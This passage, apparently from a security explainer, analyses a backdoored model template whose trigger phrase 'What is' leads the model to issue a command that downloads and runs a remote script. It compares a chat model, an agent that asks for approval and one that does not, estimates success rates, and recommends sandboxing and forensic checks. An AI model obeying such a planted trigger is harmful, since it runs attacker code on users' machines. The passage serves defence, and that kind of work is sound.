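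Whether a command works also depends on where the model runs. Mir2k's command needed the model file on the user's computer, so it would find nothing on an employee's laptop if the shop kept the model on a central server. A command that downloaded its script from the internet would still work there.

#### The agent that asks

Here the attacker only needs the employee to click once to approve the command. The approval request is useful only if it shows the complete command and the employee reads it. Someone who approves dozens of routine commands a day may not notice an unfamiliar web address.

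The risk grows with each message that contains the trigger. Suppose the model follows the instruction 60% of the time, close to the success rate of one agent in Fogel and colleagues' tests, and the employee approves one in ten of the resulting requests. The attack would then succeed on 6% of these messages, and the chance of at least one success in 30 messages would be 1 − 0.94<sup>30</sup>, or about 84%. The approval rate is invented, and a real employee might become suspicious after the first few requests. But if the trigger is a common phrase, an employee who rejects nine in ten requests could still let an attack through within a day.

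#### The agent that does not ask

With no approval step, the script runs as soon as the model follows the instruction, so the remaining protection has to come from limits on the agent itself. The agent should run in an isolated environment that holds no valuable credentials, can open only the project's files, and can connect only to approved addresses. If the script's address isn't approved, the command fails even if the model issues it. These limits also help when an agent does ask for approval, because they still apply if someone approves a command by mistake.

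The same differences guide the investigation if the shop later learns that the template was malicious. For the first employee, the reviewer searches saved chats for the printed command, then checks the computer's command history to see whether anyone ran it. For the second, the reviewer checks the agent's log, which should list each request and whether the employee approved it. For the third, one message containing "What is" is enough reason to treat everything the agent could reach as exposed, unless reliable records show that the command failed or never ran.
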